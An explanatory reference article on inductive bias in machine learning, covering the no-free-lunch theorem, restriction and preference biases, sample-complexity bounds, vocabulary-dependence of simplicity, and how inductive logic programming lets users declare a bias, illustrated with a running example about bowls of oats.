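# Control over inductive bias in learning systems and why it matters for safety

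## Why a learner needs assumptions beyond its data

Machine learning programs derive rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The examples cover only some of the cases a program will later meet, so something other than the examples has to determine its output in the rest. Computer scientists call this other factor *inductive bias*. Designers can check a system's outputs on the examples they have, but its behavior elsewhere depends on its bias, which they may have chosen deliberately or never examined. It therefore matters for safety who or what sets the bias. In systems that learn logical rules, a user writes down much of it, while in neural networks most of it arises from the way training works.

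*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of predicting whether a bowl of oats will be tasty from three observations: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it reeks. Each possible bowl is an *instance*, or input, described by three binary digits, so 110 stands for a bowl that is hot and bright and does not reek. The *label* is the answer that the learner should predict, tasty or not. A *hypothesis* is a candidate function that assigns a label to every input, and the *hypothesis space* is the set of all hypotheses that the learner can output. The learner receives training examples, which are some of the inputs with their labels, and returns one hypothesis. *Generalisation* is the step from the training examples to other inputs.

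Tom Mitchell's 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* gave the field its working definition of bias. A bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than agreement with the training instances (quoted in Gordon and desJardins, 1995, *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*). The definition covers both limits on which hypotheses a learner can represent and rankings among those it can represent. Gordon and desJardins prefer a wider definition that also counts agreement with the data as a bias. Mitchell's is more useful for studying control because it covers exactly the choices that the data leave open.

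In one example from the literature, a learner has seen two blocks on a table. A small blue cube stayed put and a small red sphere rolled off. If the learner prefers to describe blocks by size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it uses only shape, it will conclude that cubes are stable. Both conclusions fit the two blocks, but the first predicts that a small blue sphere will stay put and the second predicts that it will roll off.

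### Other things called bias

Statisticians use "bias" to mean the difference between an estimator's average guess, taken over many possible samples, and the true value. *How to Shift Bias* finds, in a simple model, that a maximally strong inductive bias minimizes this statistical bias if the inductive bias is correct for the task, and maximizes it if the inductive bias is wrong.

In newspapers, "bias" in AI nearly always means prejudice against groups of people. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives the example of word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words that a program learns from text. In one set learned from Google News articles, "nurse" is closer to "female" than to "male". *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) points out that social prejudice can persist even when designers carefully choose socially neutral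 inductive biases, because the only available data may contain it.

Engineers also use "bias" for the constant that each unit in a neural network adds to its weighted inputs. In the equation of a straight line, y = Ax + B, the number B is a bias of this kind. The *inductive* bias of a learner that fits such lines is the assumption that the relation is a straight line. Bridewell and colleagues use this example to show the effect of a wrong assumption. If the true relation is y = x², the learner will stay inaccurate however much data it receives.

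### Five bowls of oats

Suppose someone tastes five of the eight possible bowls and writes down the results.

| Input | Hot | Bright | Reeks | Tasty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 000 | no | no | no | no |
| 001 | no | no | yes | no |
| 010 | no | yes | no | unknown |
| 100 | yes | no | no | unknown |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | unknown |

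There are 2⁸ = 256 functions that assign one of two labels to each of eight bowls. Each tasting rules out half of the remaining functions, so 8 are left after five tastings. These 8 functions agree on the five tasted bowls, but together they give every possible combination of labels for the other three.

| Rule: a bowl is tasty if it is... | 010 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot and bright | no | no | no |
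| hot, and either bright or reeking | no | no | yes |
| hot, and either bright or not reeking | no | yes | no |
| hot | no | yes | yes |
| bright, and either hot or not reeking | yes | no | no |
| hot (for reeking bowls) or bright (for the others) | yes | no | yes |
| at least two of: hot, bright, not reeking | yes | yes | no |
| hot, or else bright and not reeking | yes | yes | yes |

Each column has four yeses and four noes. Most people who look at the five results will guess that hot bowls are tasty, but the results themselves give that rule no advantage over the other seven.

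The even split would occur with any labels. If a function fits the training examples, flipping its output on one input outside them gives another function that also fits. The fitting functions therefore come in pairs that disagree about that input, so half of them output yes for it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the count for any finite case. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already labelled, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain, and exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign each label to any given unseen input. In the oats example, n = 8, k = 2 and m = 5, so 8 functions remain, with 4 for each label. Tasting more bowls would not break the tie. After seven bowls, two functions would remain, and they would disagree about the eighth.

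Mitchell (1997) argues in the textbook *Machine Learning* that an unbiased learner cannot generalise. One might try to build such a learner by starting from simple hypotheses and allowing every combination of them with "and", "or" and "not", until the hypothesis space contains every possible function. The learner can then represent the truth, whatever it is, but it has no basis for predictions outside its training examples, because the hypotheses that fit those examples always produce a tied vote on any other example.

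A learner needs assumptions beyond its data to decide which pattern is the natural one. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19. An unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the learner must predict its value at 0. The identity function, f(x) = x, gives 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the same three points and gives 9. This second function belongs to a family of only 361 functions, exactly as many as there are straight lines in this arithmetic, even though it may look tailored to the data or drawn from a larger, more flexible family. Statistical theory gives a reason to use a small family, which is that it protects against fitting accidents in the data, but it gives no rule for deciding which small family to use.

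Choosing the simplest hypothesis also requires an assumption beyond the data, because simplicity depends on the language of description. The section *7.6 Limitations* of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence shows this with three yes/no variables that can be re-encoded as three others without losing information. Some rules that are a single symbol in the first encoding become complicated in the second, and vice versa. A preference for simplicity may be an excellent bias, but it is still, in the words of *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), "a special and substantive assumption about what models are good".

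### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert turned this kind of counting into a theorem about learning algorithms in general. For yes/no labels without noise, the theorem is as follows.

A learning algorithm is a fixed mapping from labelled training examples to a hypothesis. If the training inputs cover only part of a finite set X, the algorithm's *off-training-set error* is the share of the remaining inputs that its hypothesis labels wrongly. For any such choice of training inputs, the equally weighted average of this error over all 2^|X| possible true binary functions on X is exactly 1/2 for every learning algorithm.

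We can check this with the oats example. Whatever a learner predicts for the three untasted bowls, one of the eight remaining functions agrees with it on all three, three disagree on one bowl, three disagree on two, and one disagrees on all three. The average error is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1)/8 = 1/2. The same is true for any other labels of the five tasted bowls, so the average error over all 256 functions is also 1/2. Wolpert's full version also allows the link between inputs and labels to be random. It requires a suitable way of scoring mistakes, such as counting each one equally, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the result can fail under other scores.

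Cross-validation is the routine practice of holding back part of the data and choosing whichever method predicts that part best. Wolpert (2020) shows in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that choosing the method that predicts it worst performs just as well when averaged over all possible functions.

Few people believe this result has much to do with practice, because it averages over all functions equally. Giving every function equal weight amounts to assuming that past labels carry no information about future ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis in which Rao and colleagues describe this uniform average as the definition of a random universe where learning is impossible. It is unsurprising that all algorithms do equally badly in such a universe.

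Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence that real-world data are far from uniformly random. They measure structure by how much the data can be compressed, using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Uniformly random data can almost never be compressed. The chance that a random string of bits has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself is below one in 500,000. Yet they used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard image datasets far enough to reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly at random. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into the shape of images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised even though the tables had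 no spatial structure, so one broad preference for simple functions seems to work in many domains.

Wolpert answers that the uniform average was a mathematical tool, not a description of the world, and that the world's non-uniformity does not by itself determine which algorithm to use. This follows from his formula for expected performance, which sums over all pairs of a hypothesis and a true function. Each pair is weighted by the probability that the learner outputs the hypothesis and the probability that the function is the true one given the data. The learner determines only the first probability, so good performance requires a match between the learner and the problems it faces.

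Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert concedes too little. He once claimed that all algorithms are equivalent on average, and they seem right that he needed to justify the uniform weights behind that claim and never did. They keep a weaker claim that needs no averaging: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it performs badly while another such algorithm performs well. In the oats example, if the truth is "hot and bright", a learner that settles on "hot" mislabels both hot, dull bowls, while a learner that settles on "hot and bright" labels every bowl correctly. The first learner fails because its bias doesn't match the facts, not because the situation is unlearnable.

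A learner can acquire only part of its bias from experience, by keeping the assumptions that worked on earlier problems. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting argument to whole problems instead of single inputs, and find that past problems leave every possible next function equally open. They imagine a vast population of creatures, each wired to compute one function, that die if they answer a daily test wrong. After three days, every survivor has a perfect record. But if the original population was drawn uniformly from all functions, the survivors do no better than chance on day four. Selection among creatures or learning methods can sharpen a bias that was there at the start, but it cannot produce the first one.

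The most ambitious candidate for a universal bias is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) argues that this method also relies on an assumption about the world, because it considers only patterns that a computer could generate. The method is also impossible to run on any computer.

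Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and an explicitly stated class of hypotheses. Learning theory can show that these algorithms do about as well as the class permits. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point about the theory's guarantees, which hold relative to a restrictive choice that somebody has to make. On this view, a person supplies the bias to the algorithm along with the data.

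### Bias as a missing premise

Mitchell's textbook contains a second definition, more exact than that of 1980, which treats the bias as whatever premises would turn the learner's guess into a proof. Write D for the training examples, x for a new input and L(x, D) for the label that the learner gives x after training on D. The inductive bias of the learner is any minimal set of assumptions B such that, for every true function, every set of training examples D drawn from it and every input x,

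(B and D and x) ⊢ L(x, D).

The sign ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. "Minimal" means that B contains nothing the inferences could do without.

Mitchell compares three learners, which give different answers on the oats. The first is a rote learner, which stores the five results and answers only for those bowls. Its answers follow from the data alone, so its B is empty, and it never generalises. The second considers only rules that join conditions with "and". Each rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, which gives 27 rules, and one more rejects every bowl. Only "hot" and "hot and bright" fit the table. If the learner answers only when all the fitting rules agree, it labels 010 not tasty and declines to answer on 100 and 101. Its B is the single assumption that the true rule is among the 28, and the label for 010 follows deductively from that assumption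 and the five results. The third learner always adopts the narrowest rule that fits, here "hot and bright", so it answers no on all three bowls. This requires the further assumption that a bowl is not tasty unless the examples force the opposite conclusion.

Each added premise lets the learner cover more inputs but also gives it more ways to be wrong. Under this definition, inspecting a bias would mean reading B and checking whether it is true of the oats. But the definition does not require B to be written down or short. Some B exists for any learner without randomness, but at worst it is an enormous list of what the learner would output after every possible set of examples, which nobody could use to foresee anything.

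### Logic programs and neural networks

A *logic program* is a set of if-then rules together with a set of facts. One of the rules for oats might be:

`tasty(X) :- hot(X), bright(X).`

The sign `:-` stands for "if", the comma for "and", and X for any object. Given the facts `hot(bowl7)` and `bright(bowl7)`, the computer deduces `tasty(bowl7)`. A system that learns logic programs searches for rules that, combined with the known facts, imply the positive examples but not the negative ones. The learned rules are text, so someone who wants the rule to cover dull bowls as well can delete `bright(X)` and know what will change.

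A *neural network* is a large numerical formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. In its smallest form, a single unit, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and squashes the total into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as no or yes. Larger networks feed the outputs of many units into further layers of units. Training begins from weights that are usually random. A *loss function* measures how far the outputs are from the labels, for example by summing the squared differences, and *gradient descent* reduces it step by step. For each weight w the computer works out how the loss L would change if w grew slightly, and then moves w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

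w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer repeats this step many times, updating all the weights at once.

A single unit can classify the oats. With weights of 2, 0 and 0 for hot, bright and reeking, and a constant of −1, its total is positive for exactly the hot bowls. With weights of 1, 1 and 0 and a constant of −1.5, its total is positive for exactly the bowls that are both hot and bright. Both settings classify all five tasted bowls correctly. Training can end up closer to one or the other depending on the starting weights, the step size and when training stops, even though neither rule appears in the training program.

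How much this matters depends on the inputs a learner meets after training. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish it from the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns whole problems on which a learner generalises poorly. Under a distribution shift, a model that does well on familiar kinds of input can fail on new ones. Hellström and colleagues describe a collection of photographs in which every picture of a snowmobile also contains snow. A learner may come to rely on the snow and then fail to recognise a snowmobile indoors. They also report a comparison of six common image collections, in which the performance of object detectors fell on average to less than half when researchers tested them on a collection other than the one used for training.

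In the oats example, if the kitchen kept serving the same five bowls, a learner's answers would never show which of the eight rules it had picked up, because all eight give the right answer for those bowls. Once the kitchen starts serving hot, dull bowls, the rules "hot" and "hot and bright" give different answers for each one.

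## Limiting the hypotheses, ranking them, and what counts as control

Two of Mitchell's three learners considered only *conjunctions*, which are rules that join conditions with "and". A limit like this is a *restriction bias*. It removes hypotheses from the hypothesis space, so the learner cannot return them whatever the data are. A *preference bias* ranks the hypotheses that the learner can represent, without removing any, and the learner returns the highest-ranked one that fits the data.

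Learning about the oats takes both a restriction and a preference. The restriction to conjunctions settles bowl 010, but it leaves "hot" and "hot and bright" tied on bowls 100 and 101, so the learner needs a preference to choose between them. Mitchell's third learner prefers the most specific rule. Another learner might prefer the rule with the fewest conditions.

| Bias | Rule returned | 010 | 100 | 101 |
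|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| conjunctions only | none | no | undecided | undecided |
| conjunctions only, shortest first | hot | no | yes | yes |
| conjunctions only, most specific first | hot and bright | no | no | no |

Suppose someone now tastes bowl 010 and likes it. No conjunction fits all six results, so the restricted learner has nothing to return. Poole and Mackworth describe the same collapse in *The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, and add that a single mislabelled example can cause it. A learner that can represent all 256 functions and merely prefers short rules would instead return the shortest rule that fits all six results.

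Algorithms that learn *decision trees*, which are flowcharts of yes/no questions about the features, work in this second way. A tree can represent any of the 256 functions, and the usual algorithms favour small trees. *Decision Tree Learning*, a set of course notes from Montana State University, says a preference is generally better than a restriction, though some systems have both. Systems that learn logic programs need restrictions. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) points out that the space of possible programs is infinite unless something limits it, such as a cap on the number of variables in a rule, and calls choosing a suitable limit a major challenge.

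Gordon and desJardins describe restrictions by their strength and their correctness. A restriction is strong if it leaves few hypotheses, and correct if the hypotheses it leaves include the true rule. A stronger restriction can more easily exclude the true rule.

### What a strong restriction buys

In return for that risk, the learner needs fewer examples. Suppose that a learner has a finite hypothesis space H containing |H| hypotheses, and that it always returns one that fits every training example. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a randomly drawn input. The designer chooses a tolerable error ε (epsilon) and a tolerable probability δ (delta) of ending up with a hypothesis worse than that. The number of training examples, m, is large enough if

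m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Poole and Mackworth prove this in *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, and the proof is short. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is above ε. A bad hypothesis labels one random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

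Suppose the bowls have ten yes/no features instead of three, and the designer wants an error of at most 10% (ε = 0.1) with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The number of conjunctions rises from 28 to 3¹⁰ + 1 = 59,050. Its natural logarithm is about 10.99 and that of 1/0.05 is about 3.00, so about 140 examples are enough.

Without the restriction, the hypothesis space contains all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions from the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs to yes or no. The bound rises to about 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of possible inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, that many random draws leave on average about one input unseen, so the learner has memorised the answer for almost every input and has hardly anything left to generalise to. The gap between the bounds with and without the restriction widens quickly with more features. For 30 features, 5% error and 99% confidence, Poole and Mackworth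 calculate 752 examples for conjunctions and almost 15 billion for all functions.

The proof does not assume that the true rule is a conjunction. If a learner finds a conjunction that fits 140 random examples, that conjunction probably has an error below 10%, even if the true rule is more complicated. If every conjunction is far from the true rule, probably none will fit, and the designer will notice. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* calls this property "what you see is what you get", meaning that when the hypothesis space is small enough for the amount of data, performance on the training examples is a good guide to performance on others like them. The theory does not establish whether a small space contains any good hypothesis, so the designer still has to judge that from knowledge of the subject matter.

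### Weights in place of limits

A preference can provide nearly the same guarantee. Before seeing any data, the designer gives each hypothesis h a positive weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1. A fitting hypothesis h then has an error of at most ε, except with probability δ, if

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)).

The only change in the bound is that ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. The only change in the proof is that each hypothesis h gets a share δP(h) of the failure probability δ instead of an equal share. If all the weights are equal, P(h) is 1/|H| and the bound is the same as the first one.

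In the ten-feature example, a designer could keep all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, divide half of the total weight equally among the 59,050 conjunctions, and spread the other half over the remaining functions. Each conjunction then has a weight of 1/118,100. If a conjunction fits the data, the bound is about 147 examples, only seven more than if the designer had excluded all other functions. If only some other function fits, the bound is about 7,135 examples.

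Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, builds a general recommendation on this kind of result. Wilson uses a version of the bound that also covers hypotheses with some training errors:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

Here R(h) is the error on new inputs and R̂(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. The weights do not have to describe how likely each hypothesis is to be true. If they are badly chosen, the bound still holds but is looser.

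Wilson's term for a preference that rules nothing out is a *soft inductive bias*, and the paper's running example is curve fitting. The learner fits a polynomial

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_J x^J

to a set of points by choosing the coefficients w. The traditional protection against wild curves is a restriction: keep the highest power J small. Wilson leaves J large and has the learner minimise the misfit to the data plus a penalty,

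γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + … + γ^J w_J²,

where γ (gamma) is a number greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 costs 4 on x² and 32,768 on x¹⁵. If the points lie on a straight line, many high-order curves may pass through all of them, but the line is the cheapest, so the learner prefers it. If the points follow a more complicated curve, the learner pays for as many higher powers as it needs.

Wilson used three curves of different complexity and varying amounts of training data to compare a second-order polynomial, an ordinary fifteenth-order one and a fifteenth-order one with the penalty. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two in every case. Wilson concludes that restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because real data rarely satisfy a constraint exactly. As further evidence, Wilson cites work by Finzi and colleagues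 on molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate. A soft preference for treating rotated copies alike often worked as well as a strict requirement, and it did much better where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

All of these bounds assume that the inputs in use come from the same probability distribution as the training inputs. The error ε is an average over that distribution, so a hypothesis can meet the bound while being wrong about every member of a rare group. If 5% of the bowls in training are hot and dull, a rule that mislabels exactly those bowls has an error of 5%, which is below the 10% that the designer accepted. If the kitchen then changes its menu so that half of the bowls are hot and dull, the same rule's error rises to 50%.

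The penalised polynomial has a similar weakness. Suppose all the training points have x between −1 and 1, and the fit leaves a coefficient of one trillionth on x¹⁵. Within that range the term changes the prediction by at most one trillionth, and its penalty is practically zero, but at x = 10 it adds 1,000 to the prediction.

### Simple in which vocabulary?

The weighted bound holds for any weights that the designer fixes in advance. It therefore doesn't justify the nearly universal practice of putting the most weight on simple hypotheses. A designer who picked 59,050 bizarre functions and divided half of the weight among them would get the same guarantee, though probably none of those functions would fit the data.

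Simplicity again causes trouble because it depends on the words available. The best-known illustration is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue". In one common version, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" make different predictions about the rest.

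The same trick works on the oats. We can call a bowl *hight* if it reeks and is hot, or if it does not reek and is bright. We can call it *brot* if it reeks and is bright, or if it does not reek and is hot. Someone who knows whether a bowl is hight, whether it is brot and whether it reeks can work out whether it is hot and whether it is bright.

| Bowl as hot, bright, reeks | Same bowl as hight, brot, reeks | Tasty? |
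|---|---|---|
| 111 | 111 | yes |
| 110 | 110 | yes |
| 011 | 011 | no |
| 000 | 000 | no |
| 001 | 001 | no |
| 010 | 100 | unknown |
| 100 | 010 | unknown |
| 101 | 101 | unknown |

The five tasted bowls have the same digits in both vocabularies, so a learner that prefers the shortest conjunction receives the same training table and returns the same rule, that a bowl is tasty if its first digit is 1. A first digit of 1 means "hot" in the first vocabulary, so the learner accepts the hot, dull bowl 100 and rejects the cold, bright bowl 010. It means "hight" in the second, so the learner rejects the hot, dull bowl and accepts the cold, bright one.

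The effect of restricting hypotheses to conjunctions also depends on the vocabulary. In the first vocabulary, both surviving conjunctions reject bowl 010, so that bowl looked settled without any preference between them. In the second, the surviving conjunctions are "hight" and "hight and brot", which disagree about bowl 010 but both reject bowl 100.

The mention of reeking in the definition of "hight" does not show that the feature is artificial, because "hot" can be defined in the same way. A bowl is hot exactly when it reeks and is hight, or does not reek and is brot. To someone who grew up with "hight" and "brot", "hot" is the feature with the strange definition. Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, objects that Goodman's argument needs this symmetry to be perfect, and that perfect symmetry exists only in contrived circumstances, such as a translation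 of the whole of science into grue-like terms. In a real kitchen, a thermometer gives similar readings for all hot bowls but not for all hight ones, so a cook who knows about thermometers has a reason to prefer "hot". The learner has only the table, so it does not have that reason.

Poole and Mackworth are relaxed about the problem. In the textbook's section on *Limitations*, they note that human language evolved to be useful and that people often choose data formats that make learning work. Some algorithms that learn well from a photograph stored as a grid of pixels may fail on the same photograph in a format that sharpens gradually as it downloads. This is a sensible defence of simplicity in practice, but it attributes the success to the choice of format, and a designer who chooses the features has already chosen much of the bias.

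Simplicity still depends on the choice of vocabulary when it is measured in a programming language that can express any computation. Solomonoff induction measures it this way, giving more weight to shorter programs. Its supporters point to the *invariance theorem*, which says that for any two such languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for the other. The constant does not grow with the data, so it matters less per observation as the data accumulate. But Sterkenburg points out that for any particular data set, a suitable pair of languages can make the difference as large as one likes. With only five bowls of oats as data, the translator could easily be longer than the programs it translates.

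Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity is what makes Solomonoff induction work. In theory, its predictions converge on the right ones for every pattern that a computer could generate. The proof requires only that every such pattern gets some weight, not that shorter programs get more, and the same predictors can be described without mentioning program length. Any predictor that a computer can run also corresponds to some measure of description length, so it can be presented as favouring simplicity by that measure. Sterkenburg concludes that advice to approximate Solomonoff induction gives a designer almost no guidance. It is more useful to work out which assumptions a learning method makes and which kinds of data they suit.

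*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* reaches a related conclusion from ordinary learning theory. Neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, and many researchers explain this by saying that training selects the simplest of the fitting functions. The paper objects that the classical theorems concern the size or flexibility of a whole class of hypotheses, not the simplicity of the individual functions in it. A small class of complicated functions gets the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. Conversely, simple functions can form a very flexible class. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet some choice of α will reproduce any pattern of yes/no labels on any number of suitably placed points. The paper finds no comparable theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction, and argues that appeals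 to "simplicity" have hidden the lack of a proof.

The weighted bound applies to individual hypotheses and gives useful numbers for real networks, so it looks like a counterexample. The method, as Wilson describes it, is to train a network, compress its file, and give more weight to hypotheses with shorter files. Lotfi and colleagues used such a bound to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of no more than 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* replies that the number is low only because a network that fits these photographs happens to compress well under the chosen weights, which the theorem does not guarantee.

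Both sides can be right. The bound is a valid guarantee after training, for inputs like the training inputs, but it does not explain why short descriptions and accurate predictions go together. The paper considers three possible explanations: the world is simple, people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or particular fields such as image recognition have structure that suits particular learners. It endorses none of them and treats the first as too sweeping to explain much. The compression experiments by Goldblum and colleagues show that several kinds of real data have structure that networks can exploit. A preference for simplicity therefore has empirical support, but this support comes from particular kinds of data in particular formats and does not automatically carry over to a new vocabulary or to inputs unlike those in the experiments.

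### Four tests of explicit control

Every learner has a bias, and a designer influences it just by choosing the features. That sense of control is too weak to be useful for safety, so this reference uses its own stricter definition. A designer has *explicit control* over a bias to the extent that the designer can state it, enforce it, foresee its effect on new inputs, and change one part of it without changing the rest.

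Stating a bias means writing it down before training in a form that another person can read and check. For example, "only conjunctions of hot, bright and reeks, shortest first" states a bias. "Prefer simple rules" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether "hot" or "hight" counts as simple. An enormous list of outputs, the worst case of Mitchell's B, also doesn't qualify because no person could check it.

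Enforcement means that the learner follows the statement, which decision-tree learners can fail to do. Their stated preference is for small trees, but searching through all trees would take too long, so the usual algorithm picks one question at a time, starting at the top, and never revises earlier choices. As a result, it can return a larger tree than necessary. Poole and Mackworth call this influence of the search method a *search bias*, and the Montana State University notes describe the preference for short trees as only the "approximate bias" of one such algorithm.

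Even a restriction built into a system's structure may hold only approximately. Engineers design convolutional networks, a type of neural network for images, so that shifting a picture shifts the network's internal responses by the same amount. Wilson reports that sampling errors inside these networks break this property in practice, and that another type of network without the built-in restriction can follow it more closely after training. Enough contrary data will override a soft bias. Wilson counts this as an advantage, and for accuracy it often is, but a designer who needs a learned rule never to depend on a certain feature needs a restriction.

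The third ability is foreseeing what the bias will do. For the oats, anyone can work out by hand that the restricted learner will reject bowl 010. The penalised polynomial is harder to predict. Its designer has stated the bias in one line, and the computer minimises exactly that formula, but the prediction at x = 10 may depend on a coefficient nobody would notice. So a designer can state and enforce a bias without being able to foresee its effect away from the training data, where it matters most.

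The last test is whether the designer can change one part of the bias without changing the rest. If the cook decides that brightness should play no role, deleting that feature leaves ten possible conjunctions, of which only "hot" still fits the five results. The preference for short rules doesn't change. Gordon and desJardins argue for keeping biases explicit and separate from the search procedure for this reason. In their example, an expert knows that 50 of a problem's 200 features are relevant. The expert can simply tag those 50 if the system represents relevance explicitly. Otherwise, someone has to edit the program or tag individual hypotheses, of which there could be an astronomical number. They also warn that separate biases can interact, and that few researchers had studied how, so changing one part may still affect others.

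Each test is a matter of degree, and a learner that passes all four can still have an incorrect bias. Suppose a bowl is tasty if it is hot and also either bright or reeking. The designer who allowed only conjunctions has full explicit control, but "hot" is wrong about bowl 100 and "hot and bright" is wrong about bowl 101. Reversing the preference between these hypotheses only moves the mistake from one bowl to the other. To remove it, the designer has to relax the restriction to conjunctions, but the five tastings don't show that this is necessary.

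## How logic-based learners let the user write the bias down

*Inductive logic programming* (ILP) is machine learning in which the examples, the background knowledge and the learned model are all logic programs. The user supplies *background knowledge*, B, which consists of the facts and relations that the system may build rules from. The user also supplies positive examples, E⁺, which are statements that should follow from the learned program, and negative examples, E⁻, which should not. The system then searches a hypothesis space for a program H that meets two conditions:

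- B and H together entail every statement in E⁺. Such a program is *complete*.
- B and H together entail no statement in E⁻. Such a program is *consistent*.

A program that is both complete and consistent is a solution. Most ILP systems also make a *closed-world assumption*, treating a statement as false if it is neither in B nor implied by B.

Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with four people. Alice and Bob are Lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. The background knowledge encodes this as six facts, such as `lego_builder(alice)`. The facts don't include Bob enjoying Lego, so the closed-world assumption treats it as false. Alice is the positive example of a happy person, and Bob, Claire and Dave are the negative examples. The hypothesis space contains six rules.

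| Rule: a person is happy if they... | Who comes out happy | Complete? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| build Lego for a living | Alice, Bob | yes | no |
| are an estate agent | Claire, Dave | no | no |
| enjoy Lego | Alice, Claire | yes | no |
| build Lego for a living and are an estate agent | nobody | no | yes |
| build Lego for a living and enjoy Lego | Alice | yes | yes |
| are an estate agent and enjoy Lego | Claire | no | no |

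Only the fifth rule is a solution, partly because the space is so small. The one-line program `happy(alice)` also fits the examples, as does the rule that people are happy if they enjoy Lego and are not estate agents. For a plumber who enjoys Lego, that last rule gives a different answer from the fifth. The space excludes both programs because someone decided that rules may not name individuals or use "not". ILP systems give users several ways to write such decisions down.

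### Declaring which rules are allowed

The background knowledge already restricts what can be learned, because most systems can use only the relations in it. It can express more than a table of features. A single line, `add(A,B,C) :- C = A+B`, defines addition for all natural numbers, whereas a table would need n³ entries to cover n of them.

On top of the background knowledge, the user supplies a *language bias*, which limits the form or behaviour of the rules that the system may learn. The most popular kind is the *mode declaration*. Suppose the task is to learn a relation called `target` between a list of letters and a single letter. The background relation `head(A,B)` means that B is the first element of list A, and `tail(A,B)` means that B is what remains of A without its first element. The user might declare:

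`modeh(1, target(+list,-char)).`
`modeb(*, head(+list,-char)).`
`modeb(*, tail(+list,-list)).`

A `modeh` line specifies which relation may appear in a rule's conclusion, to the left of the `:-` sign, and a `modeb` line specifies which may appear among its conditions. The number in front is the *recall*, which caps how often one rule may use the relation, and a star means no cap. A user who knows that people have at most two parents can set the recall of `parent` to 2. The words `list` and `char` are types. A plus sign marks an input, which must already have a value when the computer reaches that condition, and a minus sign marks an output, which the condition itself supplies. A # sign marks a place for a particular constant, such as a number or a name.

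These declarations admit the rule

`target(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B).`

which picks out the second letter. The list A goes into `tail`, which yields a list C, and C goes into `head`, which yields a letter B. The declarations reject the same conditions in the other order:

`target(A,B) :- head(A,C), tail(C,B).`

Here C is a letter, but `tail` needs a list.

A *metarule* fixes the shape of a rule and leaves blanks for the relations. The *chain* metarule is

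`P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).`

where P, Q and R are the blanks. If the user supplies this metarule, the relation `parent` and some examples of grandparents, a system can fill in the blanks to get

`grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).`

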